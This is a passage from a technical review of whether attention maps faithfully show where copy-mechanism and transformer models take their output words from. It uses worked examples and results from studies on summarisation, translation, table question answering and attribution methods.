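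The model generates full stops, even though every article contains some it could copy. This often lets it end a copied sentence early at a grammatical point, but in many other cases it makes no visible difference. In the model's summaries, 52% of the five-token sequences that end with a full stop also appear in the article, compared with 12% in the human summaries. So about half the time, the model used the vocabulary route to generate the same full stop that came next in the article.

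Wilber and colleagues found more generally that when p_gen was high, the model often produced the next word of a phrase it was already copying. A generated word can therefore appear in the middle of a passage that matches the source exactly, while the attention moves along the same passage. Neither the text nor the map would show that the model had switched from copying to generating, so matching text and a neat diagonal on the map are both weaker evidence of copying than they seem.

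#### Forcing the model to generate

Wilber and colleagues also intervened on the gate. They set a minimum value p_min and replaced p_gen at every step with

p*_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) · p_gen

This is the same as multiplying the copy gate g by 1 − p_min. At a p_min of 0.5, the copy route has half its usual influence, and at 1 it has none.

For the article about Sterling, the first sentence of the summary did not change up to a p_min of 0.5. At 0.75, "contract" became "deal", and "managed just six goals" became "scored just six premier league goals". Another sentence incorrectly credited him with three goals. At 1, the summary opened with a Manchester derby that the article never mentions and got the player's age wrong. For an article about the model Bella Hadid, the same setting produced several placeholders instead of names.

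The results at 1 are more informative than those at 0.5. With the copy route closed, the attention weights still fed the context vector, but the vocabulary route couldn't recover the facts from it. The copy route was therefore necessary for names and numbers in these articles. At 0.5, a cell with a weight of 0.9 and a gate of 0.8 still contributes 0.36 after the gate is halved, which may be enough for its word to be chosen. Wilber and colleagues illustrate the effect with a few randomly chosen articles and don't count how many words changed. They also applied the change at every step, so an early substitution could alter the rest of the summary.

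### Supervising where the model points

If training leaves the route and the cell undetermined, developers can try to determine them with labels. Choi and colleagues compared nine earlier models, five of which train the switch between the routes explicitly. One of the five is the model of Gulcehre and colleagues, which uses labelled pointers.

Choi and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with a sum of three penalties. The first is for giving the correct word a low probability in the vocabulary distribution. The second applies to the attention weights:

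attention penalty = −log S(w)

It is small when most of the attention falls on cells that hold the correct word. The third trains the gate, and Choi and colleagues tried two versions. With "force-copy", the model learns to open the gate whenever the correct word occurs anywhere in the source. With "force-copy-unk", it learns to open the gate only when the word is also missing from the vocabulary.

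They tested both against an ordinary copy model on news summaries and on RotoWire, a dataset of basketball reports paired with tables of statistics. An automatic system extracted factual claims from the reports and checked them against the tables.

| Model | Mean copy gate, news | Correct claims, basketball | Basketball numbers with a gate above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy model | 0.773 | 87.1% | 57.1% |
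| Force-copy | 0.848 | 93.3% | 62.3% |
| Force-copy-unk | 0.018 | 95.4% | 0% |

Even in the ordinary model, the gate favoured generation for 42.9% of the numbers, although numbers are the words that readers would most readily assume were copied. When the gate favoured generation, 77.6% of the numbers were correct, slightly below the 80.4% when it favoured copying.

The force-copy-unk model got the most facts right, yet its gate never favoured copying for any of these numbers, because they were all in the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the attention penalty, which still teaches the model to look at the matching cell before it generates the number. An attention map of this model should therefore correctly show which table values match the words in the report, but it would wrongly suggest that the model copied those words from the table.

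Supervision of this kind determines the route more reliably than the cell. The attention penalty uses the sum S(w), so when the word is "21", attention to the goals cell and attention to the age cell satisfy it equally. The labels used by Gulcehre and colleagues mark a single position, but in their summarisation data it is always the word's first occurrence. In the footballer's row, that rule would select the goals cell even when the sentence gives her age, producing a map that is sharp and consistent but highlights the wrong cell. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the best solution would be a correct label for every copied word, but such data rarely exists.

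Another approach is to change the architecture. *Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) describes a model with a switch that determines at each point whether to copy. When the model copies, a pointer network selects a whole stretch of the input, such as a full name. This makes it explicit whether the model copied, and a longer stretch is less likely to occur twice than a single word, although the sentences about Sterling show that it can. The evidence of copying in this model is the stretch the pointer selects. The model builds its context vector from a separate set of weights, the ordinary attention weights.

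### What to plot instead of the raw weights

The simplest improvement is to show the gate next to the map, as Roberti and colleagues did. See and colleagues shaded the words of their example summaries by p_gen, and abisee's tool for the same summariser, *Attention Visualizer*, displays each word's generation probability with a heat map of the source. Showing the gate would reveal that it was closed at "acted", but would not resolve cases where values repeat or where either route could supply the word.

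A better plot divides the probability of the printed word w among everything that contributed to it:

share of cell i = g · a_i / P(w) if the cell holds w, and 0 otherwise

share of the vocabulary = (1 − g) · P_vocab(w) / P(w)

The vocabulary gets a column of its own, and each row sums to 1. Here is how the new rows would compare with the raw weights in the examples so far:

| Printed word | Darkest cell in the usual map | Shares in the new plot |
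|---|---|---|
| "21", with the original weights for the footballer's row | Goals, 0.64 | Goals 72%, age 27%, vocabulary 1% |
| "acted" | Ned Kelly, 0.8 | Vocabulary 100% |
| "2003", held by two cells, with the gate open | A cell with another value, 0.4 | Each "2003" cell 50% |
| "2003", also in the vocabulary | The "2003" cell, 0.9 | That cell 25%, vocabulary 75% |

Unlike the old plot, the new one takes account of the word that the model printed. The raw weights are fixed before that word is known, so they include candidate cells that did not supply it. *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Shankar and Sarawagi, 2019) builds a similar correction into the model itself, recomputing the attention once the output word is known and passing the result to the next step. On five translation tasks and two word-inflection tasks, this gave better BLEU scores and more accurate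 alignments than existing forms of attention. This indirectly supports the new plot, since it suggests that weights match inputs to outputs better when they take the printed word into account.

The calculation depends on the model's design. For CopyNet, the shares come from its copy scores, because its ordinary attention is not directly involved in copying. Bafna and colleagues' transformer averages several attention heads (components that each compute their own weights) to produce its copy distribution, so a map of one head would be the wrong starting point. Bao and colleagues' notation allows the gate to take a different value for each word. If it does, the calculation must use the gate value for each cell's own word.

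The model may have used the table even when the vocabulary share is large. The force-copy-unk model generated its numbers, but it had learned to attend to the right cells first, and the context vector could carry information from those cells. The shares show only how much of the word's probability came from each route and, within the copy route, from each cell.

### How to settle the question for a given model

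Anyone who can run the model can collect the evidence by saving the gate, the attention weights, the printed word and its probability in the vocabulary distribution at each step of every test example. Two rates would then show how far to trust the usual map: how often the darkest cell holds the printed word, and how often that cell contributes more than half of the word's probability. Reporting them separately would help for words missing from the vocabulary, words in both the vocabulary and the table, and values that occur more than once.

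The shares don't establish whether the word depended on the copy route, as the two examples with a share of 25% showed. A direct test is to close the gate at a single step, keep the earlier words fixed, and see whether the model prints the same word. This avoids the drift in Wilber and colleagues' experiment, where the gate changed at every step. If the word stays the same, the vocabulary route would have produced it anyway.

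One can apply the same test to a single cell by removing its contribution to the copy route and leaving everything else unchanged. If two "2003" cells each have an attention weight of 0.3 and a cell with another value has 0.4, removing either "2003" cell leaves 0.3 against 0.4, so the model prints the other value. Printing "2003" therefore required both cells, although neither was the darkest in the row. This tests only copying, because the removed cell's vector is still in the context vector. Testing whether the model used the cell at all requires changing the table itself.

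## Does the weight on a position measure use of the cell there?

A cell can influence the output through the context vector even when the copy route contributes nothing. The same attention weights build the context vector, but they don't reliably measure this influence, because they apply to input positions, which the map labels with the cells found there. Most encoders put content from other cells into the vector at each position, so weight on one cell's position can bring another cell's content into the context vector.

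### How content moves to a neighbouring position

Suppose an encoder reads the footballer's row from left to right, and each vector consists of 30% of its own cell's content and 70% of the previous cell's. Real encoders don't mix in fixed proportions, but the effect is similar. If the decoder puts a weight of 0.9 on the goals position and 0.1 on the season position, the context vector contains

season: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

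goals: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

player: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

If "1978" is in the vocabulary, the decoder could generate it from this blend. The map for the word "1978" would then show a dark square at the goals cell, and a reader would think the model had read from the wrong column.

The copy route can't work this way. When a model copies from a position, it outputs the word in the table there, whatever the vector contains. With an open gate, the weights above would give "21" a probability of 0.9 and "1978" a probability of 0.1. If both routes share the same weights, training therefore pushes the model to attend to the cell itself when it copies, but not when it generates. This conflict may be why Roberti and colleagues had to shift their model's weights by one position before copying with them.

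An encoder like Bao and colleagues', which computes each vector from a single column, avoids the problem. Transformers mix information across positions much more. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measures how strongly each vector in BERT responds to small changes in each input token. A token typically accounts for only 30.6% of the response of its own position's vector after the first layer, and 10.7% after the last. Most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token influences the vector more than the position's own token does.

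A linear transformation of a last-layer BERT vector could still pick out the original token from its sentence 93% of the time. The token labels on a BERT attention map are therefore seldom arbitrary, but the vector behind each label also carries a lot of content from other tokens.

### Attention compared with word alignments

In translation, researchers can test the labels by checking whether the most-attended source word is the one that the output word translates. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) does this for six recurrent models from the University of Edinburgh, comparing their attention weights with word alignments from fast-align, a statistical program that learns alignments from translated texts. The first score in the table is the share of output words for which the most-attended source word matches fast-align's choice, and the second is the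 share of attention that falls on the words fast-align chose.

| Translation direction | Same source word | Attention on fast-align's words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

Five of the models agree with fast-align on about three quarters of the words. In the German-to-English model, the word with the most attention differs from fast-align's choice about 85% of the time. The attention appears to be off by one position throughout the example sentence that Koehn and Knowles print, yet the model still translates well. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They had seen equally large mismatches with other training data, so this was not a single failed training run.

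Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used alignments that people had made by hand for 508 German-English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent models, one of which fed its previous attention result back into the decoder. That model had an alignment error rate of 0.37 and the other had 0.60, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++, an older statistical aligner. The share of attention on the aligned source words also depended on the type of word the model was producing:

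| Output word | Attention on aligned source words |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles, such as "off" | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

The order gives some support to using attention maps as evidence of copying, because copy mechanisms mostly handle numbers and names. But even for numerals, 27% of the attention fell on other words.

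Attention matched the human alignments much less closely for verbs than for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately. For verbs, much of the attention outside the alignments went to adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects, which can all help a translator choose the right form. Ghader and Monz concluded that a model needs to attend to these other words to translate verbs correctly. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the English words already written make the next verb easier to guess.

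### How much of the mismatch comes from the encoder

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, suspected that off-by-one maps arise because the encoder passes information to neighbouring positions. They trained transformers with no encoder, so that the decoder attended directly to the vector of each source word and its position. They expected better alignments because no mixing could occur before the decoder.

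The alignment error rate improved slightly for German to English (0.43 to 0.41) but worsened for Chinese to English (0.43 to 0.46). Translation quality fell by 3.1 and 2.4 BLEU, respectively. In a Finnish-English version, removing the encoder also made the attention more diffuse in every layer, probably because the decoder had to gather the context that an encoder would have supplied. Keeping cells separate therefore makes the labels accurate, but the model may still attend to several words for each word it writes.

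This experiment doesn't settle what happened in Koehn and Knowles' German-to-English model. The ordinary transformer Tang and colleagues started from had an error rate of 0.43, which is too low for a map that is consistently off by one.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, measured the effect of mixing more directly, using models that transcribe or translate speech. To find how much each moment of a recording mattered, they blanked out random parts of it thousands of times and tracked how much the model's word probabilities changed. Then they did the same to the encoder's output vectors. If mixing were the only reason attention disagreed with the first measure, attention should agree almost perfectly with the second.

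Attention matched the relevance of the encoder's vectors better than that of the recording, but still far from perfectly. In a model that transcribes English, the correlation rose from 0.58 for the recording to 0.75 for the encoder's vectors. In one that transcribes Italian, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. Mixing therefore explains part of the gap, and sometimes only a small part. Papi and colleagues conclude that attention captures 49–63% of the relevance of the input, but these figures are correlations written as percentages, and a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that attention accounts for half of the relevance.

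### Which output word the weights belong to

At each step, a transformer's decoder takes in the word it has just written and predicts the next one. Its attention may go to the part of the input that corresponds to either word. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model translating from German has written "a" and is about to write "student". The early layers attend mostly to "ein", which means "a", and the later layers to "Schüler", which means "student". In a map drawn from an early layer, the dark square for "student" would therefore be at "ein".

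Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, tested how much this matters by extracting alignments from the same transformers in two ways. The usual method uses the attention from the step when the model is about to write a word, and theirs uses the attention from the next step, when that word has become the decoder's input. The table gives alignment error rates in percent.

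| Translation direction | When writing the word | One step later | fast-align |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.3 | 20.9 | 28.5 |
| English to German | 36.5 | 25.7 | 30.4 |
| French to English | 27.5 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| English to French | 23.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Romanian to English | 33.6 | 27.4 | 33.6 |
| English to Romanian | 35.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

Waiting one step reduced the errors in every direction. The last column also shows that fast-align makes many errors, which probably explain some of the disagreement Koehn and Knowles found between it and the attention weights.

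The improvement depends on choosing the right layer. Chen and colleagues used the fifth of six layers for the usual reading and the third for their own, later reading. If they had used the fifth layer for the later reading, its error rate from German to English would have been 80.5%. Averaging all the layers, as many plots do, gave error rates of 40.9% for the usual reading and 54.7% for the later one.

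The usual reading is at a disadvantage because the model computes its attention weights before it has chosen a word. Given the footballer's row, a program that picks words at random according to their probabilities could print "21" on one run and "1978" on another with the same weights, which can't line up with both. One step later, the decoder has the chosen word as its input. Chen and colleagues checked this by training small networks to identify words from the decoder's internal vectors. The networks identified the input word more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time.

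The later reading gives better alignments, but it can't show what produced a word that the model has already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore use the earlier weights in their analysis. In copying, the weights in the mixture formula at a given step also belong to the word printed at that step, so a map of them needs no shift.

Anyone reading a map one output word at a time should therefore find out which layer it shows and whether the labels give the word going in or the word coming out. A quick check is whether the dark square for a name regularly appears at the following word instead of at the name itself. If it does, the map probably shows attention to words the model has already written.

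### A large weight on a short vector

The end-of-sentence marker, with its near-zero vector, is an extreme case of a general problem, because a position's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. If f(x_i) is the transformed version of the vector x_i at position i, an attention head in a transformer computes

output = Σ_i a_i f(x_i)

Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring each position's contribution by the length of its whole term:

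contribution of position i = a_i · ‖f(x_i)‖

A position with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.6, more than seven times as much, although it would look paler on the map.

Such extremes are unusual. In BERT, the lengths usually stay within about 22% of their average, so for most words the weight is a reasonable guide. The main exception is the token that separates two passages. It gets much of the attention, but the heads that attend to it most tend to give it the shortest vectors, so it contributes little. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words have longer vectors than common words, but no higher or lower attention weights. A map of BERT's weights would therefore tend to understate the contribution of rare words, such as names.

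They then extracted alignments from a German-to-English transformer, using either the weights alone or the full contributions. In the best layer, using the full contributions lowered the error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% with the usual reading, and from 29.8% to 25.0% with the reading one step later. Taking length into account helped in both cases, but reading one step later helped about three times as much. Chen and colleagues got an error rate of 33.3% with the usual reading on the same test sentences, compared with 47.7% here, so these figures also depend on the details of each model and its training.

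Length is still an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, even though each has a large contribution by this formula.

The correction also doesn't apply to the copy route, which uses the attention weight without the vector. Suppose a cell has a weight of 0.8 and a very short vector, and the gate is 0.9. The copy route gives the cell's word a probability of 0.72, but the cell adds almost nothing to the context vector. The cell would barely show up on a map of contributions, even though it is the source of the copied word. A map of weights would show the source but overstate the cell's influence on generation. When a model uses the same weights for copying and generation, each use needs a separate plot.

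### Attention that turns the source down

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention to the end marker lets the decoder rely on the words it has already written. To support this, they measured that reliance by adding slight random noise either to the source words or to the previous output words and recording how much the probability of the next word varied.

For example, the model generates the name "Burtone" in three fragments. The first depended almost entirely on the source, while the other two still relied heavily on it but also drew on the fragments already written. For the last fragments of split words in general, attention often went to the end marker or the final full stop. An attention map of a name may therefore highlight the right source word at first and the end marker later, even when the model has made no error.

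Across the test data, Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often these two tokens received more than half of the attention:

| Output word | More than half of attention on the end marker or full stop |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and similar words | 49.1% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Proper nouns | 16.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |

As the argument predicts, words that a model can often guess from context rank near the top and numbers rank near the bottom. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on tokens such as the end marker, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. So even when the end marker had the largest weight, the right source word often had the largest of the remaining weights.

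Ferrando and Costa-jussà defend attention as an explanation, arguing that even its apparent errors show how much the model relies on the source. Their evidence that the model uses the end marker to regulate this reliance is limited. They illustrate the noise test with one sentence, and the figures for word types show only a correlation. A more direct test would be to block attention to the end marker and check whether the source then has more influence on the next word.

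A dark square at the end marker also shows attention in only one layer. The decoder has six layers, each with its own attention to the source, so it may have got the information for a word in another layer. Readers can interpret the square correctly only if they know which token has the short vector, and that token can vary between training runs.

### Alignment is a human standard

Most of these comparisons count a map as wrong when it disagrees with a word alignment. But an alignment records which words people consider translations of each other, so disagreement shows that a map is less plausible, not that it is unfaithful. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a verb, whose subject and object may help the model choose the right translation. A map that highlights the subject would be counted as wrong even if the model used the subject. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022)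 likewise concludes that attention and alignment are similar but not interchangeable.

The usual test can also count correct attention as an error. Researchers force the model to produce the human translation because that is the one with alignments. If the model would have chosen a different word, its attention may be right for that word but wrong for the one in the human translation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a test that needs no human alignments and also covers words with no counterpart in the source. They used each explanation method to pick the most relevant source words and previous output words, then trained a new model to predict the translation model's choice from those words alone. They scored the new model by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so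 lower is better.

For a transformer, the words picked by attention gave a perplexity of 13.8. Removing each word and measuring the drop in probability gave a much better selection, with a perplexity of 5.5. Two gradient-based methods gave 10.7 and 119.5, so attention performs only moderately on this test too. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other methods rank the words after the model has made its prediction, while the attention weights are fixed by then. The test also shows only that the selected words are informative, since the new model may use them differently from the original.

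Papi and colleagues tested the original model itself by deleting the moments of a recording that an explanation ranked highest and measuring how quickly the transcription deteriorated. On a scale where 100 is best, attention scored 41.2 and their blanking method scored 52.9 at the same level of detail. Attention thus misses some of what the model depends on, even in a test that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of the correct alignment.

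The cell a person would link to a copied word is usually the cell the model copied it from. If the model copies a name that appears in only one cell, the name came from that cell, and a person would link it there too. A map that fails an alignment test on copied names is therefore a bad record of copying. The exception is a value that appears in more than one cell. A person would link "21 goals" to the goals cell even if the model had copied the number from the age cell.

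### Separating the position from its content

An experiment on the encoder's vectors could show whether a model used the cell at a highlighted position or content that had moved there from elsewhere. The experimenter runs the encoder twice, once on the footballer's original row and once with the goals changed from 21 to 35. In the first trial, the decoder gets the new vector at the goals position and the original vectors everywhere else. In the second, it gets the original vector at the goals position and the new ones everywhere else. The attention weights, the copy route and the words already written stay fixed in both trials.

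If the probability of "35" rises in the first trial, the decoder reads the number of goals from the goals position, and the label on the map is right. If it rises only in the second, the decoder gets the number from other positions.

The same method could explain the German-to-English model whose attention was off by one position. Researchers would change one German word and swap in the resulting vector only at the neighbouring position that the model attends to. If the translation changes, the encoder had moved the word's content there, so the map correctly shows which position the decoder read, but the label on that position names the wrong word. If the translation doesn't change, the decoder may have read the word at an earlier step and kept it in its state. Swapping the vectors at that earlier step would test this, and if the translation then changed, the map at the later step would not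 show where the word came from.

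## Does changing the cell change the word?

An attention map comes from a single run of the model, so it can't show what the model would have written if the table had been different. To find that out, someone has to edit the table, run the model again and compare the outputs. This tests every path from the cell to the word at once, including the copy route, the context vector and any content the encoder moved to other positions. It also works without access to the model's internals.

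### Three edits to the footballer's row

Suppose the program has written "Ilieva scored" and is about to write the next word. As before, the goals cell has an attention weight of 0.64, the age cell has 0.24, the copy gate is 0.8, and "21" has a total probability of 0.714. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an edit doesn't affect the gate, the vocabulary distribution or the scores of the remaining cells.

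If we replace the value in the goals cell with 35, the copy route gives "35" a probability of 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. The age cell and the vocabulary still give "21" a probability of 0.20. The program prints "35", so the output follows the edit.

When the goals cell is deleted, the softmax divides the attention among the other three cells, and the age cell's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.67. The probability of "21" falls only to 0.54, and the program still prints it. This result alone would suggest that the goals cell didn't matter, although it had supplied most of the probability.

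Researchers often measure deletion with a leave-one-out score, which *AttriBoT* (2024) defines as the drop in the log probability of the output:

score of cell i = log P(output | whole table) − log P(output | table without cell i)

Deleting the goals cell alone gives a score of 0.28, and deleting the age cell alone gives 0.04. Deleting both gives 4.27, far more than the sum of the two, because the probability of "21" drops to 0.01. The program then prints "1978". The method needs one run for the whole table and one more for each cell, so it takes a lot of compute for large tables.

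**Change one of two equal cells.** Separate edits to the goals and age cells can show which one the word came from:

| Edit | If goals supplied the word | If age supplied the word | If neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals changed to 35 | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Age changed to 24 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Both changed | 35 | 24 | 21 |

In the example, the age and goals cells both contribute to the probability of "21". Changing the age to 24 leaves "21" with a probability of 0.52 and gives "24" a probability of 0.19. The printed word would still be "21", matching the goals column, even though the age cell had supplied about a quarter of the original probability. The probabilities of both the old and new values are therefore worth recording along with the printed word.

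### Combining the map with the edit

| Cell in the original map | The word follows the edit | The word stays the same | A different word appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Supports copying from this cell | The model attended to the cell without depending on it | The cell mattered, perhaps as context |
| Pale | The value reached the word by another route | No sign that the cell mattered | The cell mattered, or the edit disrupted the model |

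If a dark cell's word changes to match the edit, that supports copying but doesn't prove it, because the model may have read the value through the context vector and generated it. The force-copy-unk model of Choi and colleagues would probably pass this test for numbers, although its gate never favoured copying them. A stricter test is to replace "Ilieva" with an invented name outside the vocabulary. If the model prints the new name, it must have copied it. But an unfamiliar name may itself shift the gate toward copying, so the experimenter should also compare the gate's values in the two runs.

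If editing a pale cell changes the word to match, the encoder may have moved the value to another position, or the model may have read it in a layer that the map doesn't show. If the word stays the same after an edit to a dark cell, the vocabulary route may have produced it instead, or another cell with the same value may have supplied it.

### Edits to real tables

Most cell-level tests use large language models that answer questions about tables. These models have no separate copy gate, but many correct answers are the contents of a single cell.

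Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, edited Wikipedia tables. For example, for a question about the first venue of the Asian Games, they changed "Bangkok, Thailand" to "Beijing" and counted "Beijing" as correct. The table shows the average share of answers that matched exactly.

| Table given to the model | Larger models | Smaller models |
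|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Answer replaced with a plausible value | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Answer replaced with a random string | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Answer removed | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| No table | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The models could answer few questions without the table, so most of their original answers depended on it. But they gave the edited value much less often than they had given the original one. Memorized answers are unlikely to fully explain this gap, since the larger models answered only about 6% of the questions correctly without a table. The new values may also have conflicted with other cells or been implausible.

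Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024), in *FREB-TQA*, deleted the cells needed to answer questions that involve reasoning. On Wikipedia tables, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 16.5%, and to 7.0% when they removed the whole table, so the remaining cells seem to have contained useful clues. On financial tables, two smaller models still got some answers right after the deletion, and all of those answers were "2019". The models had apparently learned that "2019" was a common answer, so a dark square on a "2019" cell would have been misleading.

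In the same benchmark, annotators made two kinds of edits to values, one that changed the correct answer and, as a control, one that didn't. On the Wikipedia tables, GPT-3.5 switched between right and wrong on 23.2% of questions after the first kind of edit and on 8.8% after the second. Some changes in output are therefore reactions to an edit that should make no difference.

Newer models follow edits to single cells much more reliably. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered facts, such as players' birthplaces and clubs' stadiums, and asked 214 matched questions about each. The table gives percent accuracy on the real version, then on the altered one.

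| Model | Look up one cell | Look up across tables | Reason over several rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

Looking up one cell is the task closest to copying, and three of these four models followed the altered table almost perfectly. The drops on harder questions suggest that the models relied on football facts from their training instead of the table. Wang and Liu found explanations that cited real-world facts, but they didn't count how many wrong answers matched the real database.

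The same kind of test works for longer texts. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries from data that included altered facts. The researchers then had it answer questions using only the obituaries, to check whether each fact from the data appeared in them.

These experiments don't compare individual edits with the attention on the edited cell. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In its maps for two language models, attention is spread over the whole table in the early layers and concentrated on a few cells in the middle ones. For a question about which nation won the most gold medals, attention in the middle layers was concentrated on "China" and the column header "Gold".

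They then tested five models, blocking attention to the whole table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. In a Llama-based model trained on tables, blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points, so a map of its last layers would show attention the model mostly didn't need. Qwen models got much worse whichever quarter was blocked.

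This shows that the models need to attend to the table, but not that they depend on the darkest cell. On 200 lookup questions, the 20 most-attended cells in the middle layers corresponded to the model's answer only 53.0% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama failed to attend to the correct cell in 52.8% of its wrong answers, but did attend to it in the other 47.2%.

### Words the model would have written anyway

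Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, looked for summary words that the pretrained transformer BART could have produced without the source article. At each step, they compared the full summariser's next-word probabilities with those of two models that saw only the summary so far. One was the same summariser without the article, and the other was the original BART language model, with no training in summarisation.

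They compared two sets of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences for every possible word, which gives a number from 0 to 2. They classed a word as one that a language model would produce anyway if both models without the article were within 0.5 of the full summariser, and as dependent on the article if both differed by more than 0.5. On XSum, the dataset of one-sentence news summaries, 17.6% of words were in the first class and 69.6% in the second.

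One summary reports that David Cameron urged Londoners to vote against Labour's Sadiq Khan. After "David", the language model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01, while the full summariser gave it 0.99, so the name depended on the article. After "Sadiq", both models gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99. The article contains "Khan" several times, and an attention map might well highlight one of them, but the summariser could have completed the name without the article.

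Agreement with a separate language model is weaker evidence. That model also gave "match" a probability of 0.99 after "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", and Xu and Durrett suspect it had memorised some of the news articles. But the summariser itself predicted "year" when it had no article, so its prediction of "match" did depend on the article.

For the words that depended on the article, the study compared several ways of scoring which source words mattered, including attention from the last layer. It tested each method by showing the model only the highest-scoring words or sentences, and by hiding them from the full article. Methods based on gradients did best. Ranking words by the effect of hiding each one separately did worse on the test that hid several at once, even though both relied on hiding words.

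The Cameron summary suggests why. Showing the model only the word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but hiding "minister" from the full article left it at 0.99. The word was nearly sufficient but not necessary, because the rest of the article provided enough information. By contrast, hiding one "Khan" lowered the probability of the start of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38, but showing that word alone left it at 0.01. Some words could be predicted only from two sentences together.

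### Does a high weight mean that the input helped?

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an input made the output more or less likely. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often this matters. They removed the highest-scoring input and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. If it became more confident, they counted a violation, because the highlighted input had been making that answer less likely.

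They averaged over three ways of removing an input and covered text classification, question answering and questions about images. The table shows the share of violations on three datasets.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

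The gradient here measures sensitivity to the attention weight itself, and multiplying the weight by it almost eliminated violations. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the product can be negative, but the size of the gradient alone also helped, even though it can't make a score negative. Raw attention therefore often highlights the wrong input, and it also doesn't show the direction of an input's effect.

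None of these models copied words, but the same thing can happen in a model that does, when its copy gate is open. In the earlier example, two cells hold "2003" and a darker cell holds another value. Deleting the darker cell raises the probability of "2003", the printed word, from 0.6 to 1, because that cell's attention had counted toward the other value.

### Learning which attention weights to trust

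A transformer has many attention heads, and an average over all of them treats useful and irrelevant heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned how much to trust each head:

score of input i = Σ over heads (coefficient of the head × its attention to i)

Suppose one head gives the goals cell an attention weight of 0.7 and the age cell 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The age cell has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. If the heads have coefficients of 1 and 0.1, the goals cell has the higher weighted sum, 0.71 against 0.18.

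To learn the coefficients for a language model, they took 2,000 examples and blocked attention to a random half of the inputs 32 times for each. They chose the coefficients that best predicted how the blocking changed the probability of the model's response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but afterwards the method can score a new response from its attention weights alone, in less than half the time of a single run.

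In one test, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended to exactly those numbers, while others attended to unrelated words. Average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary word highest, while the learned combination highlighted the relevant words.

Across summarisation and question-answering datasets, the learned scores predicted the effects of removing inputs better than average attention or gradients did, and about as well as a method that ran many deletions for every new response. So attention can contain good evidence of what a model depends on even when the usual map doesn't show it. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues both trained and evaluated their method on deletions, so any faults in the deletion test affect both the method and its evaluation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking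 Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image.

### Should researchers use attention for this at all?

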